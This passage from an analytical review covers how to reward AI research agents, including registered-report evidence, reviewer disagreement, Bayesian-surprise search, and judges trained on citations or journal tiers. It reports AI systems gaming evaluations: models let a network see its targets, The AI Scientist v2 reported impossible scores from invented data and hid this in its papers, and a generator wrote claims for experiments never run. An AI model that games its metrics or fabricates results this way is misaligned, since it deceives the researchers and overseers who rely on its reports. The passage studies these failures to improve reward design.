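Gross and Bergstrom wrote about people, so applying their model to AI systems is an inference. A research agent corresponds to the researcher, and a judge that scores hypotheses in advance to the proposal reviewer. If the agent and the judge have the same information, they will value an experiment equally, and rewarding the agent on the judge's scores does not worsen its choice of experiments. The harm to that choice should be largest where the agent knows more than the judge.

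This could easily happen, because an agent may have run hundreds of related experiments and noticed a pattern in them, while the judge reads a one-page proposal. In the example above, the agent would give up an experiment worth 0.21 by its own estimate for one worth 0.14.

The agent may be overconfident. If the unpopular hypothesis really has a 10% chance, then the judge is right to prefer the other question. A series of results would show which of them is right. Gross and Bergstrom's model covers a single choice and leaves open whose beliefs are correct. They note that real scientists choose projects repeatedly, and that their careers depend on whether their private beliefs lead to fruitful research. An updated judge, which learns from completed studies, could use some of that experience in its later scores.

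The agent could also show the judge what it knows by submitting pilot data, as registered reports allow. But the reward would then depend on the pilot, which would give the agent a reason to exaggerate the pilot results. The judge would need logs that the agent cannot edit, or an independent rerun of the pilot.

The wording of the judge model's instructions may matter too. A judge told to score an experiment by how much the result would change its own estimates will give low scores on any controversy where those estimates already favor one side. Telling it to score by how much the result would change opinion across the field should reduce this problem, if it can identify fairly accurately who disagrees and why.

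### Positive results in registered reports

The best-known comparison of registered reports with ordinary papers is *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021). It compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper had a positive result in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

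A newer study with closer matching, O'Mahony's *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), paired each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. Among the 381 papers with identifiable hypotheses, the average share of fully supported hypotheses was 35% in registered reports and 62% in ordinary papers. The average share with no support was 51% in registered reports and 17% in ordinary papers.

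The gap is smaller than in the earlier study, but the two measures differ. O'Mahony counted every hypothesis in a paper and put partial support in a separate category. Both studies found far fewer positive results in registered reports.

Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, a less inflated false-positive rate, or both could plausibly explain the difference. But the share of positive results also depends on which hypotheses people test.

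If everyone reports honestly, a 44% share of positive results implies that 52% of the tested hypotheses were true, assuming 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. With 50% power, it implies that 87% were true. The same share could therefore come from testing uncertain hypotheses with high power or safe ones with low power.

The 96% figure is easier to interpret. With 80% power, honest authors who published everything could not reach it even if all their hypotheses were true. Unless the ordinary papers had very high power, something else must have raised the figure, such as unpublished null results, p-hacking, or hypotheses written after seeing the data. O'Mahony checked 12 papers of each kind for signs of the last of these and found some in the ordinary papers but none in the registered reports.

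But even if the ordinary literature is biased, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from bias. Here are two possible explanations, both assuming 80% power:

- Both groups test hypotheses that are true 52% of the time, and journals publish null results about 3% as often as positive ones in the ordinary format. Registered reports then remove the bias and leave the choice of hypothesis unchanged.
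- Authors of ordinary papers test hypotheses that are true 80% of the time, and journals publish their null results about 8% as often as positive ones. Registered reports then remove the bias, but they also contain hypotheses that are less likely to be true.

Both explanations would produce 44% positive results in registered reports and 96% in ordinary papers. If the second is correct, researchers may be using the guarantee of publication to test bold ideas, which would be good, or they may be taking less care over which ideas to test, which would be bad. Maziarz notes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that the format also encourages replications. Researchers may choose to replicate findings because they doubt them.

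The choice of hypothesis also complicates comparisons of reliability. *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect* points out that positive results replicate less often when the hypotheses were less probable to begin with. A field could therefore report everything honestly and still have a poor replication record because it tests less probable hypotheses.

A randomised trial could help separate these explanations, and Nosek (2022) proposed one to the US National Science Foundation in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports*. If researchers learn their format after choosing a question, any difference in positive results must come from how they carry out and report the study. Telling them the format before they choose can also show whether it changes the questions they pick.

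### Are the questions less interesting?

Ratings of the papers themselves are more direct evidence about the choice of question. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) were concerned, among other things, that registered reports might reduce novelty. They had 353 researchers each review a pair of papers, drawn from 29 registered reports in psychology and neuroscience and 57 ordinary papers. According to The Publication Plan's *Are Registered Reports living up to expectations?* (2021), the registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, including novelty, creativity and importance. The gap was largest for the rigour of methods and analysis.

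This is some reassurance that registered reports need not be dull. But the researchers who adopted the format early may have been unusually careful or had unusually good ideas. The comparison also could not include questions that authors never proposed because they expected reviewers to reject them.

A small pilot gives a better view of how reviewers behave when they cannot see results. In 2015 the journal *Comparative Political Studies* invited papers for a special issue and required that they omit all mention of results. Authors could submit either a plan for a new study or a completed study without its findings. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016), written by the issue's editors, describes what happened. The editors received 19 submissions, nine of them plans for studies that had not started. They rejected eight of the 19 without review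 and sent ten to reviewers, and one author withdrew. The journal accepted three.

The editors had worried that authors would register a long list of hypotheses so that at least one would succeed. Some tried, but reviewers noticed and objected. Reviewers also paid more attention than usual to theory, to the importance of the question and to whether the design could answer it. Papers without a clear theory had little chance of acceptance. Findley and colleagues call this closer attention possibly the greatest success of the project, but note that nobody reviewed the same papers in the ordinary way for comparison.

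Null results caused more trouble, and reviewers repeatedly asked whether a null would advance the debate. For many of the rejected papers, and even one of the accepted ones, they thought it would not. Some found the theory implausible from the start, so showing it was wrong would teach them little. Others thought that a simpler theory already explained the facts, or that the experiment was so far removed from the theory that a null would count only against the experiment.

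The editors illustrate how hard this judgement can be with a 2014 study in which two political scientists reported that conversations with gay canvassers had a large and lasting effect on support for gay marriage. The journal later retracted the paper over alleged fraud. The editors asked whether an honest version, submitted without results, would have deserved publication in a leading journal. Earlier research suggested that the effect would be small or absent, so reviewers might have seen little point in the study, but a large, genuine effect would have been an important discovery.

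The editors also considered how authors would adapt if this kind of review became common. They expected authors to submit studies that test two established theories with opposite predictions against each other, offer a better test of a familiar theory, or take the next step in a popular line of research. They expected all of these to do better than studies proposing a completely new theory. The first kind is close to what Gross and Bergstrom's simulation predicts when reviewers consider what the field would learn.

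The editors disagreed about whether this would be good for their field. Some welcomed more steady, careful testing and a record of theories that had failed. Others feared that it would discourage ambitious work on problems such as inequality and migration. Three accepted papers are too few to settle the disagreement. Reviewers did value importance when they had no results to distract them, but they were reluctant to approve studies that would be interesting only if they succeeded, and many tests of ambitious hypotheses are like that.

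### Choosing a design for its likely result

Reviewing plans in advance doesn't stop researchers from favouring positive results if they can predict which plans will produce them. The philosopher Maziarz calls this pre-hacking. A researcher registers a design because of the result it is likely to give, then follows the plan and reports everything accurately.

The argument rests on two claims, that journals and careers reward results that differ from what others have published, and that results often depend on small, defensible choices. Maziarz cites a study that identified nearly 7,000 ways to analyse one kind of brain-imaging experiment and found that the outcomes varied substantially. Another study pooled 19 earlier projects and found that differences in research design affected results about as much as differences in analysis.

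Some older antihistamines cause a dry mouth, and a drug trial can compare one of them with either a sugar pill or a placebo that also causes a dry mouth. Patients tend to respond more to a placebo with side effects, so the drug looks better against the sugar pill. A company could register the sugar-pill trial, carry it out perfectly and still have chosen the more flattering comparison.

Other examples are less clear-cut. Maziarz notes that a sponsor can choose to enrol only the patients most likely to benefit from a treatment. Trials of the cancer drug trastuzumab selected patients by a biological marker and found large benefits, while a later trial that excluded the patients most likely to respond found no significant benefit. But working out who will benefit is also part of good research, as long as the conclusion applies only to those patients.

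A research agent could do something similar by testing a new training method against a badly tuned baseline. Even with a locked plan and a report that matched its logs, its positive result would be nearly worthless. A fully blind reward gives the agent no incentive to do this, but the incentive returns if developers lock the plan and still reward positive results more. A judge that scores the design could mark down an unfair comparison, but only if it knew the field well enough to recognise one.

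A journal publishes a registered report whatever the results, but O'Mahony found that registered reports, like ordinary papers, received more citations when they had more positive findings. Human researchers who care about citations therefore still have some reason to choose designs they expect to produce positive findings.

Maziarz also points out that running many studies will produce false positives even if each study is honest. If 20 teams each register a sound test of a treatment that doesn't work, about one should get a false positive at the usual 5% threshold. A developer that runs 1,000 copies of an agent on variations of a false hypothesis should expect about 50. Each report could be accurate, so readers would need a record of all the registered plans to see how many attempts had failed.

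### Disagreement among reviewers

Funders usually rank proposals by their average score, which may penalise unusual ideas that some reviewers love and others dislike. If disagreement is a sign of promise, a judge could look at the spread of scores as well as the average.

Many scientists seem to think that disagreement among reviewers counts in a project's favor. For *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) recruited biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants. In the first experiment, 313 of them ranked real project abstracts with invented review scores, four at a time. The average score mattered most. An increase of one standard deviation in the average raised a project's chance of selection by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. An increase of one standard deviation in the variance of the scores also raised the chance, by 1.8 points.

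This preference was stronger when the project was close to the participant's own field. That fits the idea that experts know things an average score leaves out, although the experiment did not test this explanation. Using the experts' preferences instead of the average alone would change about 10% of funding decisions when budgets are tight.

Tight budgets also made people more cautious. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists each picked four projects out of ten. When Carson and colleagues told them to drop one, they tended to drop one that drew more disagreement. When they could add one, they showed no clear preference for such projects.

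These experiments show what scientists would like to fund, but not which projects turn out well. Wang (2026) studied outcomes in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. A golden ticket lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, an idea the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used since 2017. To test the reasoning behind it, Wang took 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024 and compared several rules for choosing which deserved a second chance. Wang measured success by how many citations a paper later received relative to others from the same year.

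The table gives the results when each rule could pick a number of papers equal to 10% of those the conference accepted that year. The gain is in citation percentile points, compared with picking rejected papers at random.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
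| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The average score clearly did better than either measure of disagreement, and neither measure clearly beat a lottery. This is evidence against treating a lone enthusiastic reviewer as a sign of hidden quality. It doesn't rule out that such a reviewer could signal a rare breakthrough, because Wang measured average citations and about 30% of the rejected papers had no traceable citation record. The conference's reviewers had also read finished papers with results, so their disagreements may differ from disagreements about plans.

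Other evidence on outcomes is mixed. Wang describes an earlier study of 227 funded projects, which found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations. The US energy research agency ARPA-E lets programme directors choose projects themselves, and they tend to favour those that divide reviewers. Another study found that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

Reviewers can disagree about a score without disagreeing about the hypothesis. Two reviewers might both give a hypothesis a 50% chance, yet score the proposal differently because one dislikes the method. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, resolving a controversy is valuable because people hold different beliefs about what is true. Developers who use several AI judges could ask each one for the probability that the hypothesis is true, separately from the overall score. A wide spread of probabilities would be better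 evidence of a real controversy than a wide spread of scores, unless the judges are just inconsistent.

### When importance outweighs the rest

The importance of a question can outweigh reviewers' caution. Gross and Bergstrom give the example of a credible antiviral drug for COVID-19, which may be well worth testing even if most experts expect it to fail.

Even without the agent's private knowledge, a judge will prefer a hypothesis with a 10% chance to one with even odds if the less likely one is more than about 3.5 times as important. Reviewers can often see that a question is important without knowing how the experiment will turn out, and those at *Comparative Political Studies* gave importance a lot of weight.

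Importance helps a hypothesis much less when the judge thinks it is very unlikely to be true. A hypothesis given a 1% chance would have to be about 140 times as important as one given even odds to be equally worth testing. Gross and Bergstrom note that scientists declined to test some of the more outlandish COVID-19 treatments that politicians promoted, despite the stakes.

This also protects against rewarding grand claims that are unlikely to be true. In the worked example, rewarding positive results by importance favoured a hypothesis that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true and was worth 100. A judge who multiplies importance by the expected shift in beliefs would value it at about 0.001, since hardly anyone would believe a single positive result. But the judge would also turn down the rare agent that had good evidence for such a claim but no way to share it.

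## What happens when research agents are rewarded for results

Under a result-dependent reward, an agent with a good hunch can run the experiment and collect the reward if it was right, without having to persuade a judge. But the evidence so far suggests that this reward mostly teaches agents to pick ideas that are easy to carry out. If it taught them to choose well, developers might accept the added incentive to misreport.

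### Turning ideas into scores

Si and colleagues ran the most direct test by rewarding a model for the measured performance of its ideas. In their software, a language model reads each idea and the existing code, then writes ten alternative sets of changes. If a set doesn't fit the code, the model can revise it up to twice. The software takes the first set that fits, runs the experiment when processors are free and records the result.

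The team gave the system two tasks. The pre-training task starts from nanoGPT, a compact program for training a small language model from scratch. Programmers already compete to make this program reach a fixed validation loss as fast as possible. Validation loss is the model's prediction error on text held back from training. The post-training task is to improve GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt with others in the same group. The algorithm trains a small model to solve math problems, and the score is the model's accuracy on problems held back from training.

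In both tasks the experiments had a fixed time limit. If $L$ is the validation loss and $a$ is the highest accuracy reached during the run, the rewards were

$$R_{\text{pre}}=\begin{cases}1/L & \text{if the idea runs}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{post}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if the idea runs}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

The model could propose anything from a changed setting to a new architecture. The share of ideas whose code ran depended on which model wrote it. At least 90% ran when two Claude models from late 2025 coded their own pre-training ideas, compared with 42% to 78% when GPT-5 coded the ideas of various models.

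### Searching with the scores

Si and colleagues first used the scores in an evolutionary search, which puts past ideas and their results into the model's prompt. After an opening round of new ideas, half of each batch at first consisted of variants on ideas that had beaten the baseline, and this share grew as the search went on. For the rest of the batch, the model received a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different.

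On the post-training task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. On the pre-training task, ten rounds of search cut the time needed to reach the target loss from the baseline's 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry in the competition took less than 2.1 minutes.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the winning post-training recipe in round two by simplifying the algorithm and tuning its settings. It then stopped improving, as did GPT-5. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas. The team didn't check whether the winning recipes also work on larger models or other data.

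### Training on the same scores

The team then used the scores as a reward to train the model Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas. In each round the model proposed 256 post-training ideas or 128 pre-training ideas, and the software ran them all. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the post-training task and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the pre-training task. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear trend.

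Even the higher averages are below the unmodified baseline's scores of 0.480 on the post-training task and about 0.307 on the pre-training task, so the trained model would still have earned more on average by proposing no changes.

The two common tricks that came to dominate the model's pre-training ideas were both easy to implement. One replaces the network's normalization method with a similar one, and the other averages the network's weights over recent training steps.

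### Why reliable ideas won

The size of the rewards explains much of this. The best pre-training idea from the evolutionary search reached a loss of 3.141 in the fixed time, for a reward of 0.318. An idea that runs but achieves nothing gets 0.307, and one that crashes gets 0. The best idea's reward is therefore less than 4% higher than the reward for an idea that achieves nothing. If the idea that achieves nothing always runs, one as good as the best has to run more than 96% of the time to get a higher average reward.

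The post-training reward favors ambitious ideas more. An idea that reaches 69.4% accuracy earns more on average than a harmless change if it runs at least 69% as often. But complicated ideas often fell short of even that threshold. Most of the coding failures came from ideas that needed elaborate changes or extra software packages.

An agent can raise its average just by getting more of its ideas to run. Suppose every pre-training idea that ran had only matched the baseline. Increasing the share that ran from 63% to 80% would then have raised the average from 0.194 to 0.246, with no improvement in the ideas themselves. The real results varied more, but the example shows that a rising average is weak evidence of better research taste.

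Si and colleagues suggest several causes, including too little variety in the original model, no incentive to explore and an executor that can't carry out complex ideas. Researchers disagree about which to fix first, and so do models. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* used the case as a test question about the best next step. The researchers' own choice was a better executor, and GPT-OSS 120B chose the same. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the learning objective because over 90% of ideas already ran, but that average hides the failures of the complex ideas. A better executor would help because zeros from failed ideas would no longer obscure the small differences between ideas that work, but it wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to explore.

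### Accurate scores are not enough

The collapse happened without any misreporting. The model that proposed ideas never reported its own results, since the software measured them.

The code could still have corrupted the measurement. During development, models several times changed the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then froze the evaluation settings and added a function that makes the network predict one token, or piece of text, at a time. For the post-training task, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the executor could not change. These precautions protect the score from cheating but don't encourage the model to explore.

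Similar narrowing can occur when nobody trains the agent. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which a model edits a training program and the software keeps any edit that improves a score. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, the text of the edits continued to vary, but the number of distinct kinds of idea fell by 50–70%.

The gains also became less trustworthy. By round 300, the improvement measured inside the loop was 2.0 to 2.6 times the improvement on separate tests. Some of this gap may be the usual shrinking of gains on different tasks, since the separate tests included, for example, harder science questions. But a loop that tries hundreds of edits against one score will also keep some that improve only that score.

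### Systems that select for good test results

The software around a model can encourage this problem by choosing which experiments to report. Machine learning researchers normally train on one part of their data, use a second part, the validation data, to choose between versions, and save a third, the test data, for a final measurement. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score will be too high. With five equally good methods and a test of 500 questions, the winner's accuracy would typically be overstated by about two percentage points.

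Luo and colleagues examined two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each uses a language model to score or compare finished experiments and decide which to develop or report. To rule out memorised answers, the team invented a task in which a program has to work out a hidden rule from sequences of coloured shapes.

The team took five experiments from each of 20 projects per system and ranked them by training and validation results. In the control condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the manipulated condition, the team reversed that order, so the experiment that did best in training and validation appeared to do worst on the test. Each system then made 200 selections per condition.

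| System and experiment | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best in validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The effect was much stronger in The AI Scientist v2, which chose the worst experiment almost half the time.

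The team also looked at how the systems choose benchmarks, the standard datasets researchers use to compare methods. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each benchmark, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory showed no such preference, but only because it usually took the first four benchmarks on the list.

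In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported test scores of 97% or more, which were impossible on the data provided. Luo and colleagues had flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, which should limit an honest score to about 80% or 70%. The system had used a smaller sample of the data or made up an easier dataset, and it sometimes left this out of the finished paper. It had not looked at the test answers.

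Readers would struggle to notice such problems. An AI auditor detected them with 51% accuracy, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and with 74% accuracy when it also saw the logs and code.

These experiments tested how existing systems select results, but nobody trained the agents on those selections. A developer who used the same scoring as a training reward would teach the agent to produce whatever gets selected, including experiments on easy or invented data.

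### Rewarding surprise

A result-dependent reward could also be based on how much a result changes beliefs, the measure Gross and Bergstrom use to value experiments. An unexpected null result could then receive as large a reward as an unexpected positive one. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for such surprises. Given a dataset but no research question, the system proposes hypotheses and writes programs to test them.

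The beliefs are those of a language model. Before the experiment, the system asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts $k_0$ "true" answers. Afterwards it shows the model the result, asks $n$ more times and counts $k_1$. It turns these counts into two Beta distributions, which describe how likely each possible level of support for the hypothesis is:

$$P_{\text{before}}=\text{Beta}(1+k_0,\;1+n-k_0)$$

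$$P_{\text{after}}=\text{Beta}(1+k_0+k_1,\;1+2n-k_0-k_1)$$

Bayesian surprise is the distance between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{BS}=D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{after}}\,\|\,P_{\text{before}})$$

The system counts a result as a surprise only if the average belief also crosses 0.5. Suppose the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before the experiment, which gives an average belief of 7/32, or 0.22. If all 30 answers are "true" afterwards, the average rises to 37/62, or 0.60, and the result counts. If only 20 are, it rises to 0.44 and the result doesn't count.

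In the original version, each surprise earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0. The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, with each new one building on earlier results, and spends more of its budget on branches that have produced many surprises. It also gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited. An update in February 2026 replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in average belief.

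Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. In a separate study, people with advanced degrees in science or engineering also found 67% of its surprising results surprising. The figure was 11% when the search simply asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising.

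However, the raters did not find surprising results more useful. These results averaged 0.79 for usefulness, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for results from searches guided by other rewards. The raters spent only about a minute on each hypothesis. The study supports Bayesian surprise as a way to find results people don't expect, but not as a measure of importance.

### Why flukes and errors look surprising

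The less likely a hypothesis is, the more surprising a positive result is, and the more likely that result is to be a false positive. Surprising null results are also more likely to be wrong. In the data-cleaning example, the step still had a 65% chance of helping after a test found no benefit.

Testing many hypotheses adds to the problem. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that using one fixed threshold for many tests lets the share of false findings rise far above the intended level. An agent searching for surprises would tend to pick out those false findings.

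Coding mistakes can also produce surprising results. A program that accidentally scrambles a column of data will make a well-known relationship disappear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, notes that most of its surprising results were problems that researchers had to fix before running the experiment again. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this kind of error, and reviewers judged that 98% of 175 sampled experiments followed the plan, though correct code can still find a pattern that arose by chance.

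*When AI Does Science* (2025) reports an audit of three hypotheses from KOSMOS, a system for automated research. KOSMOS had presented one of them, a correlation between two measures of how cells respond to damage, as an interesting discovery, but the audit found that the data were indistinguishable from noise. One of the other two hypotheses held up well. A reward for surprise would have treated these two findings alike.

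Some surprises are real but redundant given earlier results. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, a follow-up on AutoDiscovery, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) point out that the original system always started from the model's initial beliefs, ignoring what earlier experiments had found. When they let the model read related results first, the number of surprises fell by about 37%.

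Rewarding only lasting surprises did not change how many the system found. The reward influenced which branch the system extended, but the system still picked at random among the hypotheses on that branch. The reward helped only after the team changed this selection step to skip hypotheses that earlier results already seemed to answer and to prefer those least like anything tested before. This increased the number of lasting surprises by about 31%.

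AutoDiscovery doesn't use surprise as a reward to train its model. If it did, the agent could gain reward by misreporting results, as with any reward for changing beliefs, and also by pretending to expect the opposite of what it actually expected. Taking the beliefs from a separate model would prevent this pretence, but the agent would still be rewarded for flukes.

### Rewarding the best of many attempts

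Basing the reward on results is therefore not enough to teach agents research taste. One possible fix is to train for something other than the average reward. A scientist with one great idea and nine failures has usually done better than one with ten forgettable successes, but the failures greatly lower the first scientist's average.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on one problem at a time with an objective that favours the highest rewards. In a form that makes different settings easy to compare, it is

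$$J_\beta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

This is close to the average reward when $\beta$ is near zero and approaches the maximum reward as $\beta$ grows (*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, 2026).

Suppose a safe idea scores 0.48 and runs 95% of the time, while an ambitious one scores 0.694 and runs 40% of the time. The safe idea has the higher average, 0.46 against 0.28. With $\beta=10$, the ambitious idea comes out ahead, at about 0.60 against 0.47. On the pre-training task, where a breakthrough earns only 0.318 instead of 0.307, $\beta$ would have to be about 77 for the ambitious idea to come out ahead. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also struggled to find one value that worked across problems, so they adjust $\beta$ automatically during training.

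Their method set records on most of the problems they tried. It produced a program for one graphics processor that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry, and it improved the best known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This is good evidence that a model can learn from results without settling for safe ideas. But the method also reuses promising earlier solutions, so its success isn't due to the objective alone. Each problem also had a score that a computer could check, which few scientific hypotheses have.

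Noisy scores would be a serious problem. Normally distributed random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ in an idea's score adds $\beta\sigma^2/2$ to the idea's value under this objective. An agent could do well by choosing experiments with erratic results and waiting for a lucky one. A single fabricated success would also be worth more, since one high score can outweigh many failures. *CURIO* (2026) adds that a large $\beta$ may discourage promising directions that look poor at first, and it proposes a separate curiosity bonus.

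### Rewarding variety

Another approach is to reward variety directly. Si and colleagues penalized ideas that shared too many words with those from the previous round. The wording stayed varied, but the rewards did not improve markedly, and the team soon stopped the experiment. A bonus for longer reasoning did no better.

Variety of wording may be the wrong target. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained models to propose software improvements and grouped the ideas into families of similar methods. During training, measures of varied wording changed by 2–8%, while measures of varied methods worsened by 18–29%. A model trained on past outcomes set the reward by scoring each idea before anyone ran it, so methods can become less varied under a result-blind reward too. More accurate scoring made this worse, with the largest family's share rising from 49.1% under the weakest scorer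 to 62.5% under the strongest.

One remedy lowers the reward for families of ideas that usually score well and raises it for those that usually score badly. The best idea from each family in a batch keeps its original reward, so a strong idea isn't penalized for belonging to a popular family. On a benchmark built from records of the nanoGPT competition, ordinary reinforcement learning increased the largest family's share from 42% to 62%, while the corrected version reduced it to 34%. With a standard bonus for less predictable text, the share was 64%.

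The gains were smaller when the team ran the ideas in a real recommendation system. The chance that at least one of the top three ideas worked rose from 79% to 83%, and the chance that the top idea worked rose from 68% to 69%.

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores several attempts as a set. It proves that, for simple one-step tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, this prevents training from collapsing onto sets of uniform actions. The proof does not cover research projects, which have many steps and rarely end in a clear pass.

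Variety alone would not catch flukes, so He and colleagues combined it with a check on separate data. Their system favours neglected kinds of edit and rejects edits too similar to recent ones. Every ten rounds, it compares the gains inside the loop with gains on data the agent never sees, and undoes recent changes if the gap is too wide. The system reduced the loss of distinct ideas by 69%. On further tests that no part of the system had used, the share of the apparent gain that proved real was 84% higher than with the ordinary loop, and the search was about as fast as before.

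## Scoring hypotheses before they are tested

If a judge scores hypotheses before the agent tests them, the agent gains nothing by misreporting its results. The judge can learn from other people's completed studies. What the agent learns about choosing hypotheses then depends on what the judge learned to predict.

Researchers have built judges that predict citations, journal prestige and benchmark scores, which are all proxies for whether a hypothesis is worth testing. Citations and journal prestige depend partly on how earlier studies turned out, so a judge trained on them can bring back the preference for positive results that a result-blind reward removes.

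### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a judge that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations. It was trained on 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them from physics. The papers in a pair come from the same narrow field and roughly the same date, because citation rates differ between fields and older papers have had longer to collect citations. The more cited paper has to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total.

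The judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning and then picks one of two papers. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, the team showed it each pair in both orders and counted its answer as correct only if it picked the right paper both times. Training raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training data ended. Training also helped when both papers had the same computer scientist as an author, so the judge was not just recognising famous names.

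The judge has therefore learned something about which papers researchers cite. But it learned from abstracts, which usually report results, so it learned to rate finished studies rather than untested hypotheses. In one comparison, it wrote that it preferred a paper partly for its "stronger empirical claims", and in another its written reasoning mentioned the "brand power" of Google's Gemini models.

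### Training an idea generator on the judge's scores

The same team used a small version of the judge to train a model that proposes research. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It makes eight attempts, and the judge compares every pair of them. The reward for idea $o_i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

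$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of ideas, and $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers $o_i$ to $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. An idea that the judge prefers to five of the seven others gets about 0.71.

The team tested the generator by showing three other language models two ideas, one generated before training and one after, and asking which would collect more citations. The majority chose the trained generator's idea for 81.5% of papers. But when the team repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the trained generator still won 73.0% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore come from writing the kind of abstract that language models tend to choose.

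The generator is told to write an abstract like those in typical academic papers, and the published examples claim results for experiments that nobody had run. One proposes a new way to make a model explore during training, then reports that the method finds more correct answers without losing accuracy. The generator made such claims before training too, so the reward did not cause them, but it does nothing to discourage them. If the judge has learned that papers with strong results collect more citations, an invented result can raise the score, and training would then reward the agent for fabricating results before it had done any research.

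The paper acknowledges that nobody tested the proposed ideas experimentally. The three models that evaluated them had picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but those papers' abstracts reported results from actual studies.

### A judge trained on journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations for other reasons. Citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and on who the authors know. Gong and colleagues trained their models to predict the standing of the journal that published a study.

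A fixed procedure turned each article into a short pitch containing only the research question and its theoretical background, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers. The models then learned to predict the journal's tier from the pitch through ordinary supervised training, with 2,094 to 5,593 examples per field.

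The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same pitches. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches without a tied vote, while the best trained model was right on 59.2% of all pitches. A model trained to reason before answering did less well, at 40.3%.

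The models' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Across the eight fields, 94.6% of the predictions in their most confident tenth were correct. Gong and colleagues suggest acting on the confident predictions and leaving the rest to human reviewers. They did not use the models to train an idea generator.

Because the pitches leave out results, an agent could not raise its score by inventing results if its own proposals went through the same procedure. But the editors who made the original decisions had usually seen the results. If a leading journal turns down a study because it found nothing, the study may appear in a lesser journal or not at all. Removing the results from the pitch hides the reason for that decision, but the decision still affects the training data. Authors also sometimes rewrite their question to fit what they found, so a pitch drawn from the finished article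 may describe a hypothesis that nobody held beforehand.

Even the lowest tier consists of published articles. The judge can learn how a leading journal's questions differ from a minor journal's, but it gets no examples of good questions whose null results went unpublished.

Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit reviewers' preference for incremental work and dominant approaches. Standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on the recent management pitches and put far too many of them in the top tier. The same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%.

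### Predicting which idea will work

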